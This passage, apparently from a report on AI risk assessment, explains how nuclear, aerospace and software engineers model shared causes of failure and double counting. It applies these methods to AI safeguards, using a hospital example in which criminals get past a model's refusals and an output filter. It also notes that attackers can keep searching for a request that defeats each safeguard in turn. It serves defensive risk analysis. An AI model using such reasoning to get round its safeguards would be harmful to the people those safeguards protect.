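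Analysts should also sort the data behind the estimates so that each event counts in only one category. The IAEA warns that the figure for power cuts in a model of internal faults sometimes includes cuts caused by weather, which are counted again in the model of external hazards. Similarly, suppose ten pumps have failed, two of them because of one contaminated fuel delivery. If the model has a separate term for shared causes, the analyst should calculate the independent failure rate from the other eight.

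### Reducing a fault tree to minimal cut sets

Fault trees offer another way to remove duplicates. A cut set is a set of failures that together are enough to cause the accident. It is minimal if removing any one failure makes the set insufficient.

In the hospital example, criminals got their phishing emails if they stole the model (1%), or if the model failed to refuse and the filter missed the emails (2%). Suppose three teams each draw a branch of the fault tree:

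- **Security team:** criminals steal the model (1%).
- **Misuse team:** criminals steal the model, or the refusals and the filter both fail (about 3%).
- **Accounts team:** the refusals, the filter and a check on the user's account all fail (1%).

Adding the branches gives about 5%. To reduce the tree, the analyst lists every cut set: {theft}, {theft}, {refusals, filter} and {refusals, filter, account check}. The analyst removes the second {theft} because it is a repeat, and the last set because it contains {refusals, filter}, which is already enough to cause the failure. The two remaining sets have probabilities of 1% and 2%, so the total is just under 3%.

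This removes duplicates but doesn't correct mistakes in the tree. If the account check would have stopped the criminals, the misuse team was wrong to leave it out, and the reduction has removed a working safeguard from the calculation. The method also detects a repeat only if both teams use the same label, so if one team writes "model theft" and another writes "loss of weights" for the same event, both stay in.

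### When simple addition is close enough

Even minimal cut sets can occur together, so adding their probabilities counts some accidents twice. Analysts often don't subtract the overlap, which is called the rare-event approximation.

| Two probabilities | How they are linked | Sum | True total | Sum too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | Independent | 3% | 2.98% | Under 1% |
| 3% and 4% | 2% overlap | 7% | 5% | 40% |
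| 30% and 40% | Independent | 70% | 58% | 21% |
| 60% and 70% | Independent | 130% | 88% | 48% |

Adding probabilities works well when the overlap is small compared with the total, as it is for a few rare events that are independent or nearly so. Small probabilities alone are not enough. The theft and misuse estimates are both under 5%, but their sum is 40% too high because so many incidents fall into both categories.

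A similar approximation turns a rate into a probability. If accidents happen randomly at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rate × time). The IAEA treats this as roughly equal to rate × time when the result is below 0.1. When rate × time is 0.1, the exact probability is 0.095, so the error is small, but when rate × time is 1, it is 0.63.

The IAEA reports that the rare-event approximation can fail in earthquake models. A strong earthquake can make many components likely to fail, so their failure probabilities are no longer small. An attacker who can try thousands of prompts could similarly make an AI model's safeguards likely to fail.

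### Adding risks from faults, fires and earthquakes

Reactor analysts regularly add the risks of core damage from internal faults, fires and earthquakes. Drouin and colleagues call this mathematically correct because the hazards are independent. The analysts are adding frequencies, meaning the expected number of accidents per year, which always add correctly as long as each accident is counted only once. Combining the probabilities of two independent events would also require subtracting the chance that both happen, but for accidents as rare as core damage, the frequency and the yearly probability are almost the same.

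A correct sum of risk estimates can still be misleading if some estimates are more conservative than others. Drouin and colleagues note that models of fire and external hazards can be much more conservative than models of internal faults. A conservative fire estimate may then hide the hazards that matter most, or push the total over a regulatory limit. Drouin and colleagues still allow the estimates to be added, but they want analysts to identify any conservatism that significantly affects the result. If an AI developer adds a measured misuse rate to a worst-case guess about losing control of the model, the total may mostly reflect the guess.

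The parts must also measure the same outcome. The IAEA notes that reactor core damage and spent fuel damage are defined differently, so it makes more sense to combine them at a later stage, as radiation releases or harm to people. Similarly, a developer shouldn't add the chance of a model being stolen to the chance of a hospital shutting down.

### Are the 24 Delphi risks mutually exclusive?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about the 24 subdomains in the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise after seeing others' answers. For each risk, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in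 losses or comparable damage of another kind.

In a supplement, Saeri and colleagues say the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive (leaving nothing out). The experts' answers show that the 24 catastrophes are not mutually exclusive as events. If nobody takes extra precautions, the experts' average probability of catastrophe is at least 10% for each of 18 risks. These add up to at least 180%, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't exceed 100% in total. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, all 24 risks have at least a 5% probability each, for a total of at least 120%.

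A sum of 180% doesn't prove that one catastrophe could fall into two categories, because a catastrophic cyberattack and a separate economic catastrophe could both happen within five years. If every catastrophe belonged to only one category, the sum would mean that the experts expect catastrophes in an average of 1.8 categories.

However, the definitions show that a single event can fall into both categories. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from AI that can, for example, help develop weapons, including when malicious people use it. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to develop or use weapons. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. They suggest using the weapons category if the harm requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and the capabilities category if any of misuse, misalignment or accident could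 cause it. This rule can sort general descriptions of risks, but it is hard to apply to an actual event, which happens in one particular way.

"Competitive dynamics" overlaps with even more categories. It refers to developers or states racing to build AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. Any harm from those systems then comes through something else, such as a cyberattack or an accident, which usually has its own category. "Power centralization" also overlaps with "inequality and unemployment", because the definition of "power centralization" includes increased inequality.

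The study therefore gives no usable total. If the averages are accurate, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5%, the highest single estimate (for dangerous capabilities), to 100%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring such a figure because they didn't ask about joint probabilities and the outcomes are probably correlated. Their main aim was to compare risks, which doesn't require adding them.

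### What a list without overlap can still miss

A list of risks with no overlap can still be incomplete. Suppose the developer who added theft and misuse to get 7% had also missed a separate 2% risk. The true total would be 5% + 2% = 7%, so the developer's estimate would be correct by luck. Correcting only the double counting would lower the estimate to 5%, which is too low.

AI risk lists often omit risks. Slattery and colleagues found that existing lists covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 20. Only 7% included risks from several AI systems interacting. The combined list may also have gaps, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some catastrophic scenarios don't fit neatly into its categories.

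Nuclear risk assessments have left out risks too. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used simplified methods for fires and external events and mostly concluded that they added little risk. According to the IAEA, later studies showed that external events might contribute more than that. Some omissions are deliberate. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, describes one PRA standard for light-water reactors that excludes sabotage and terrorism. An AI developer who copied that scope would leave out much of the misuse risk.

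Drouin and colleagues distinguish omissions that analysts know about from those they don't. Analysts can add a known omission to the model or use cautious assumptions to show that it is too small to matter. They can't do either for a risk that nobody has thought of, so Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins.

Unidentified failure modes are likely to be a bigger problem for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that traditional PRA assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, which is a poor fit for general-purpose models in open-ended settings. A developer can add an "other" category to cover what the list misses, but shouldn't set its risk to zero just because nobody can say what belongs there.

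## How did nuclear engineers learn to model shared causes of failure?

A complete list of risks with no overlap still gives a wrong total if the analyst misjudges how often safeguards fail together. Reactor engineers met this problem early because they protect reactors with duplicate pumps, valves and power supplies. Duplicates help little against a common cause failure, in which one cause disables them all. Engineers developed their methods for estimating such failures over about fifty years, often in response to accidents and criticism of earlier estimates.

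### Three control rods in the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated how often a US reactor core would melt. This had never happened in a commercial reactor, so the study team used fault trees and event trees to build the estimate from smaller failures. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the team accepted results accurate only to about a factor of ten. Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can cause much larger errors. The team knew that failures could be linked, and a table in the same appendix sorts failures from 1972 into "random" and "common mode", an older name for common cause.

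When there were too few records to measure shared failures, the team sometimes took a midpoint between the estimates from two simple models. They did this for the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. The study's figures imply that a single rod failed once in 10,000 attempts.

- **Low model:** the rods fail independently, so the chance is 0.0001³, or one in a trillion.
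- **High model:** in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all three do, so the chance is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.
- **Midpoint:** the square root of the two figures multiplied together is one in a billion.

Critics attacked this method, and after letters from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They thought the low model was absurd and saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same two figures gives one in two million, which is 500 times higher than the logarithmic midpoint.

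The two models also don't give true limits. The Fréchet bounds allow three rods that each fail once in 10,000 attempts to all fail together at that same rate, which is a hundred times the high model's figure.

Lewis and colleagues recommended giving a range instead of a single number when data are this scarce, and carrying the uncertainty through to the final result. They judged fault trees and event trees sound but were certain the study understated its uncertainty. Some of its errors raised the estimated risk and others lowered it, so they couldn't tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low.

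They also objected to the order of the work. The team looked for common causes only in accident sequences it had already selected for other reasons. By then, it could have discarded a sequence that looked negligible if its failures were independent but would be important if one cause linked them.

The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979 and told its staff to use probabilistic risk assessment with caution. One official later recalled a "chilling effect", according to an NRC history. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after operators misread a loss of coolant. The accident helped restore the reputation of WASH-1400, which had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk.

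### One fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 appeared, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. It began in a cable room below the control room that two reactors shared. The cables served both the safety systems and their backups. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of the other, according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016). Nuclear Engineering International reports that operators used a pump meant for another purpose to keep the first reactor's core covered with water.

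Lewis and colleagues found that the plant's cabling violated rules requiring separate routes for the cables of redundant systems. A fault tree based on the design would therefore have shown more separation than the building had.

The accident also exposed a subtler mistake. Eleven relief valves could lower the pressure in the reactor so that low-pressure pumps could add water. Seven failed early in the fire and the other four after five and a half hours. The WASH-1400 team later estimated the chance that those four would have failed sooner, when the core was hotter and losing water faster. It assumed that they failed at random at a constant rate, with an average life of five and a half hours, which gives a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹).

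But the four valves failed for a shared reason. They all ran on compressed air from one tank, and the operators had used them so often that the tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next. Anyone could have found the shared air tank by tracing the air lines, but not by collecting failure statistics.

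### Five kinds of dependence

Browns Ferry combined a shared fire, a shared air tank, poor installation and human error. Analysts now treat each kind of dependence differently.

| Kind of dependence | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared equipment | Several valves use one air tank | Enter the tank in the fault tree as a single event that affects every valve |
| Shared environment | A fire or flood reaches every pump | Start an event tree with the fire or flood |
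| Shared design or maintenance error | Every pump has the same wrong part | Estimate a shared fraction from failure records |
| One failure causing the next | A pump stops and the extra load breaks its partner | Use a conditional probability for the second failure |
| Linked human errors | An operator misreads an alarm and then takes several wrong steps | Raise the probability of each later error |

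Shared equipment is the easiest shared cause of failure to calculate once someone has found it. Suppose two valves each fail on their own with probability 0.001, and the air tank they share runs out with probability 0.0002. Each valve is then unavailable about 0.12% of the time, and multiplying the two valves' probabilities as if they were independent gives a 1.4 in a million chance that both are unavailable. The fault tree has two minimal cut sets, {tank} and {valve A, valve B}, which give 0.0002 + 0.000001, or about 200 in a million.

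Lewis and colleagues thought the best protection against fires, floods and similar events was to prevent them or limit their effects. The main events of this kind are few enough to list, but each could disable equipment in too many ways to list.

### The beta factor

Analysts cannot draw every shared cause in a fault tree. Nobody knows in advance which maintenance mistake will affect both pumps, although past failures show that such mistakes happen. The beta-factor model accounts for the causes left out of the tree with one number, β, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause disables the whole group.

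Suppose two pumps each fail with probability 0.001. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.001², or one in a million. If β is 10%, the calculation has two parts:

- **Shared cause:** 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- **Separate causes:** (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00000081

The total is 0.000101, or about one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the figure that assumes independent failures. If one pump has failed, there is a roughly 10% chance that the other has too, instead of 0.1%.

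Almost all of the total comes from the shared part, so making each pump ten times more reliable without changing β would reduce the total only about tenfold in this model, rather than the hundredfold expected if the pumps failed independently. Cutting β from 10% to 1% would reduce it almost as much, even if each pump were no more reliable. Using separate maintenance crews or pumps from different makers might achieve this.

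The NRC also adjusts the probability of a common cause failure when inspectors find a fault that could have affected every redundant component in a system. It uses the adjusted probability to judge how serious the finding is, and it reports that the adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the added risk.

### From one factor to several

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. With three pumps and the same β of 10%, the chance that all three fail is still about one in ten thousand, so the third pump appears to add no protection. In practice, some causes disable two pumps but leave the third working.

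Models with more parameters can distinguish failures by how many components they affect. The Multiple Greek Letter model keeps β as the fraction of a component's failures shared with at least one other component. It adds γ for the fraction of those shared failures that reach at least a third, and further letters for larger groups. The alpha-factor model instead classifies failure events. Its first alpha is the fraction of events that disable exactly one component, its second is the fraction that disable exactly two, and so on. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted models, supported by the NRC's failure database and software.

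Suppose that records from many plants, each with a group of three similar pumps, contain 100 failure events (the figures are invented):

| Pumps that failed | Events | Alpha factor | Pump failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Two | 3 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Three | 2 | 0.02 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 1.00 | 107 |

Of the 107 pump failures, 12 came from shared events, so β is 12 ÷ 107, or about 11%. Six of those 12 came from events that disabled all three pumps, so γ is 50%. If each pump fails with probability 0.001, the chance that a shared cause disables all three is 0.001 × 6 ÷ 107, or about 56 in a million. The beta-factor model would give 112 in a million.

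Both results depend on very few events. If an investigator decided that one of the two triple failures was irrelevant to the plant under study, the estimate would fall from 56 to 29 in a million. Data on shared failures are usually this scarce. One NRC report calls the data "extremely sparse" and describes much controversy over which method to use. It compares the methods on simulated failures because there were too few real ones.

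Analysts also use judgement to choose which components to group, usually putting together those that have the same maker, maintenance or surroundings. According to another NRC report, which draws on discussions with Idaho National Laboratory, uncertainties in the modelling can lead analysts to overestimate common cause failures. An average factor also cannot show how much a particular plant gains from measures such as using separate maintenance crews. O'Connor and Mosleh therefore link the factors to specific causes. The method that Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) assess in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* does the same.

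Each failure should still count only once, so if the fault tree already contains the air tank, the analyst must leave air-tank failures out of the records used to estimate β.

### When one human error makes another more likely

A technician who miscalibrates one sensor is likely to miscalibrate the next one too, perhaps because the instructions are wrong. The standard way to estimate the probability of the second error comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. The analyst first estimates that probability as if the two errors were independent, then chooses one of five levels of dependence on the first error.

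In the table below, the technician has a 1% chance of miscalibrating each sensor when working on it alone.

| Dependence | Chance of the second error after the first | With N = 0.01 | Chance of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

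If the same technician calibrates both sensors within minutes of each other, using the same instructions, an analyst might rate the dependence as high. The chance of both errors is then 0.5%, about fifty times what it would be if the errors were independent.

The formulas resemble the beta factor. At the low level, the first error carries over to the second with probability 1 in 20, and otherwise the second has its usual probability N. The carry-over probability rises to 1 in 7 at the moderate level and 1 in 2 at the high level.

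THERP has only five levels of dependence, so a small change in judgement can cause a large jump in the estimate. If N is 0.001, moving from zero to low dependence, which are adjacent levels, multiplies the chance of both errors by 51. Herberger and Boring also criticise THERP for covering the range of dependence inconsistently. Its formulas don't allow for an error that makes people more careful, which would lower the chance of a second one.

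More recently, researchers have tried to give the levels a firmer basis. In the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, analysts first identify what links two errors, then estimate the effect. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) revises the formulas.

### Why analysts set a floor

If an accident requires four human errors, each with a 1% chance, multiplying those chances gives a joint probability of one in 100 million. No operating record could confirm that figure, and it leaves out anything that would affect the whole crew, such as a misleading display, exhaustion or a faulty procedure. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that one such factor causes all four errors, the joint probability is at least that high.

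Many analysts therefore set a minimum for the joint probability of several errors, often between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Little evidence supports the exact value. The guideline for one method, SPAR-H, bases its minimum of one in 100,000 partly on how often people die suddenly of heart problems. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, noted in a report that there had been no consensus on such minimums and proposed different values for different kinds of accident.

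If many combinations of errors all receive the same minimum probability, an analyst can no longer tell which matter most or what the plant should improve. A floor works best as a safeguard against absurdly small products after someone has looked for the actual links between the errors.

Analysts also have to assess dependence before they discard any cut sets. The order of the steps mattered in WASH-1400 too. Software for large fault trees usually drops cut sets below a cutoff. Suppose an accident needs a starting event that occurs once in a thousand years, followed by three errors, each with a 1% probability. If the errors are independent, the accident's expected frequency is one in a billion per year, and a cutoff of one in a hundred million would remove it from the model. With high dependence between successive errors, the frequency is about 2.6 in a million per year, well above the cutoff.

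### One flood at Fukushima

Most of these methods deal with components inside one reactor. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. According to the IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, the reactor structures withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami bypassed several layers of protection. It flooded the emergency diesel generators and some of the backup batteries. Generators and batteries are different technologies that rarely share a manufacturing fault, but water can disable both.

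Analysts who assess each reactor separately can miss the risk to the whole site even when every individual figure is right. Suppose three reactors each have a one in 10,000 chance of a core melt in a given year. The expected number of melted cores is three in 10,000 per year however the risks are linked. But the chance that all three melt in the same year is one in a trillion if the causes are independent, and one in 10,000 if the only cause is a flood that makes all three melt.

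Separate models can also count the same help more than once. If a site has three reactors but only one emergency crew, and each reactor's model assumes that the crew will be available, the models together assume three crews. A reviewer who checked each model separately would find no error.

In a presentation on its Fukushima report, the IAEA calls for assessments to cover natural hazards that occur together or in sequence, and their effects on several reactors at once. The NRC's current handbook (2025) for assessing operating events covers common cause failure and multi-unit sites.

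### What carries over to AI

All five kinds of dependence have plausible counterparts in AI systems. An output filter and a misuse monitor might run on the same server. A new style of attack might reach every safeguard at once, like a flood. Two safeguards built from one model might share its blind spots. An attacker who steals an administrator's password might switch off the monitoring, and a reviewer who misjudges one warning might dismiss the next. A developer can search for these links without failure statistics, using system diagrams and staff rotas. Browns Ferry suggests this search should cover the system as built, including any departures from the design.

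Borrowing the nuclear numbers is much harder to justify. They come from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators, which change slowly and exist in many similar plants. Even with those records, analysts argue over a handful of shared failures. Developers replace AI models within months and have few comparable records of safeguards failing in use. An attacker who gets past one AI safeguard can also keep looking for a request that defeats the next, whereas the physical causes behind a pump's β don't adapt. The fraction of AI safeguard failures that are shared may therefore rise with the attacker's skill and patience.

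A borrowed factor could be far too low for the hospital example, where the model failed to refuse 10% of the time and both safeguards failed together 8% of the time. Suppose the developer had taken a β of 10% from pumps, assuming that one refusal failure in ten also defeats the filter and that the filter otherwise misses its usual 20%. The developer would then estimate that the filter misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%, of the emails that get past the refusals. That would put the rate at which both safeguards fail together at 2.8%, about a third of the true figure. THERP's "high" level would give 6%, which is still too low.

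A borrowed factor is still better than the zero that a developer implicitly assumes when multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities. It can also serve as a quick test, because a safety case that no longer holds when 10% of failures are shared depends heavily on independence. Passing that test proves little, since the real fraction could be much higher. Unlike reactor operators, AI developers can also attack all the safeguards together thousands of times at little cost and count the joint failures, although the result holds only for the kinds of attack they try.

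## Do backups and diverse safeguards fail independently?

The nuclear methods for shared failures mostly deal with identical backups, such as three copies of the same pump. Designers can also place backups apart or build them on different principles, and people writing a safety case can look for different kinds of evidence. Accident investigations and experiments suggest that these measures help, but often much less than multiplying the failure probabilities would imply.

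### Two seals in one cold joint

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from leaking through the joint, with the second as a backup in case the first failed.

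The same conditions weakened both rings. When the booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap that each ring had to fill. A warm ring springs back quickly enough to fill the gap as it opens, but the coldest part of this joint was about −2°C, and near that temperature a compressed ring recovers its shape five times more slowly than at 24°C. The Commission also found that rainwater could have frozen in the joint and stopped the second ring from sealing.

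Engineers had known since a test in 1977 that the joint bent the wrong way under pressure. NASA nevertheless classified the joint in 1980 as "1R", with the R for redundant, while noting in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. NASA removed the R in December 1982, but the Commission found that managers still expected the second ring to work except when the parts fitted unusually badly. Their analysis covered the shape of the joint but ignored the effect of temperature on the rubber, despite a warning in the flight record. Every launch below 16°C showed heat damage or leakage at an O-ring, compared with only four of the 21 launches at 16°C or above.

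The contractor, Thiokol, had first proposed two seals in different positions, arguing that they would depend on different manufacturing tolerances. It later switched to two seals of the same type, partly because they made the rocket easier to assemble. The original pair would have been more diverse, but both seals were rubber rings, so cold could still have affected both. Diversity protects against a particular cause of failure only if the backup responds differently to that cause.

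### Three hydraulic systems and one engine

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke up in flight. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and any one of them was enough to keep flying. Debris from the engine led to the loss of all three. The crew of Flight 232 reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but crashed while trying to land. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), 111 of the 296 people on board were fatally injured. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents.)

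Shortly after the crash, an aviation safety expert told the Los Angeles Times (*Fear of Flying*) that design engineers expected such a failure about once in 300 years. The crash revealed a cause that a calculation based on three separate hydraulic faults would leave out, though one accident can't disprove the 300-year figure.

The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems of the same kind. It noted that poor predictions of secondary damage had also contributed to the crash in Japan of a Boeing 747 that lost all four of its hydraulic systems. The board instead asked for research into backup controls with a different power source. It also wanted regulators to review how well existing aircraft protected their power sources from shared damage.

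The engine had failed because of a fatigue crack in a fan disk. The disk had stayed in service after six inspections, and the crack was already about half an inch long at the last one. The NTSB pointed out that inspectors usually worked alone with little supervision, and it recommended that a second person also check critical parts. Repeated inspections are not independent chances to find a crack if each inspector uses the same method and expects cracks in the same places.

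### How far off were the Shuttle estimates?

Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported both estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report on the accident. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

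*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's most recent risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the shuttle's actual past risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared the results with earlier predictions.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
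| NASA managers, before the accident | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Working engineers, before the accident | About 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Hamlin's retrospective estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Hamlin's retrospective estimate for the period before *Challenger* | 1 in 10 |

The retrospective figures also come from a model, but they fit the record much better than the managers' figure. If the risk of loss per flight was 1 in 10, the chance of at most one loss in 25 flights was about 27%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in those flights was about 1 in 4,000.

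Feynman found that NASA had preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities, and that officials took each successful flight with a damaged seal as evidence that the next would be safe. The managers' figure did not come from multiplying component failure rates wrongly assumed to be independent. But a proper calculation would not have closed the whole gap. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before the accident was about five times what a detailed risk assessment would have predicted at the time, and they attribute most of the difference to risks that the two Shuttle accidents later revealed.

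Experience did not steadily reduce the risk either. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk. The large reductions came after accidents had exposed those sources.

### How aircraft certification treats independence

Aircraft regulators put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that failures are independent. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1B*, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. The guidance counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on two failures being unlikely to happen together until it has looked for a cause that could produce both.

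The industry's methods for doing this are in ARP4761A, a recommended practice that the engineering body SAE International published in December 2023. It describes three searches:

- **Zonal safety analysis** looks at everything in one part of the aircraft that a leak or loss of cooling could affect.
- **Particular risk analysis** starts from an event such as a bird strike or an engine burst and traces what it could damage.
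- **Common mode analysis** looks for errors that redundant parts could share, such as a software bug or a bad batch of components.

Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024) describe the third search in detail in *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace*. Engineers list the minimal cut sets for each severe failure and pick out every pair of component failures in the same set. An AND gate would multiply the probabilities of these paired failures, so engineers check each pair for a shared cause. A pair that forms a whole cut set needs protection, because one shared cause would be enough for an accident. A link between two failures is less urgent in a set of four or more.

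As with the shared air tank at Browns Ferry, one shared part can make joint failure much more likely than the product of the separate failure probabilities. Two flight computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours would easily meet a joint limit of one in a billion per hour if they were independent. If they share a power supply that fails once in ten million hours, their joint failure rate is about a hundred times the limit.

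Nuclear analysts often estimate the shared part with a beta factor. Lanzani and colleagues say aerospace engineers usually don't assign a probability to common modes because finding one is impractical. Instead, the engineers try to remove the link or show that it doesn't exist. This avoids an unreliable number, but the result depends on how thoroughly they search for links. Like the reactor standard mentioned earlier, the FAA's definition of external events leaves out sabotage.

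### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Separating two computers does not help if both run the same faulty program. Physical parts wear out at different times, but a software bug is present in every copy from the start. *N-version programming* is meant to solve this by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Eckhardt and colleagues (1991) point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that the success of redundant hardware does not show that redundant software will work as well.

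Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, without working together, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

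The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, joint failures would have been expected on only about 130 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs.

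Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, arguing in part that the students had not followed a rigorous enough development process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had misdescribed their work. A stricter process might well have produced fewer bugs, but it would not necessarily have made the remaining bugs independent.

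Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced the failures to their causes. Sometimes different programmers had made the same logical mistake, which suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, different mistakes caused failures on the same inputs. They concluded that small changes, such as using different programming languages, would probably do little to prevent such shared failures.

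Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for the most critical systems, where the required failure rate is extremely low. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, testers would need to observe them for about that long, which is more than 100,000 years. Justifying the assumption would therefore require the same long test that the developer hoped to avoid by making it.

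The idea has become popular again because AI can write programs cheaply. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, describes people experimenting with many AI-written versions of a program from one specification. Using AI removes much of the cost that limited the method, but the versions still need to fail on different inputs.

### Why separate work still produces shared failures

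Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that separately written programs should generally be expected to fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. If two teams work independently, then:

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

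The average of θ(x) is the chance that one version fails on a random input, so its square is the chance that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance of θ(x) measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and joint failures are more common than independence predicts.

Suppose 2% of inputs are hard. Each version fails on any given hard input with probability 0.5 and never fails on the rest, so it fails 1% of the time overall. If these failures were independent, both versions would fail together at a rate of 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. The true rate is 0.02 × 0.5², or 1 in 200, fifty times higher. This happens even if the versions were developed separately, because when one fails, the input must be hard, and the other then has a 50% chance of failing too.

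Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended this to versions produced by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty for each input:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B, zero if the difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. In the example, if method B had the same 1% failure rate but its hard inputs were a different 2%, the two versions would never fail together. Versions built with diverse methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but a developer would need evidence that the methods' hard inputs differ.

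The same algebra applies to the O-rings if x is the temperature at launch, since cold made both seals more likely to fail. In the hospital example, x would be the type of request, and disguised requests would be the hard inputs.

### Two arguments for the same claim

Developers also diversify their evidence. A safety case might support one claim with both a mathematical proof and a long series of tests, which safety engineers call the two *legs* of an argument. If the legs failed independently, the assessor could multiply the remaining doubts about each.

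*The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to study an idealised argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on formal verification. In a plausible example, adding the second leg cut doubt about the claim to a third. In other cases, adding a second leg lowered confidence in the claim even though that leg entirely supported it.

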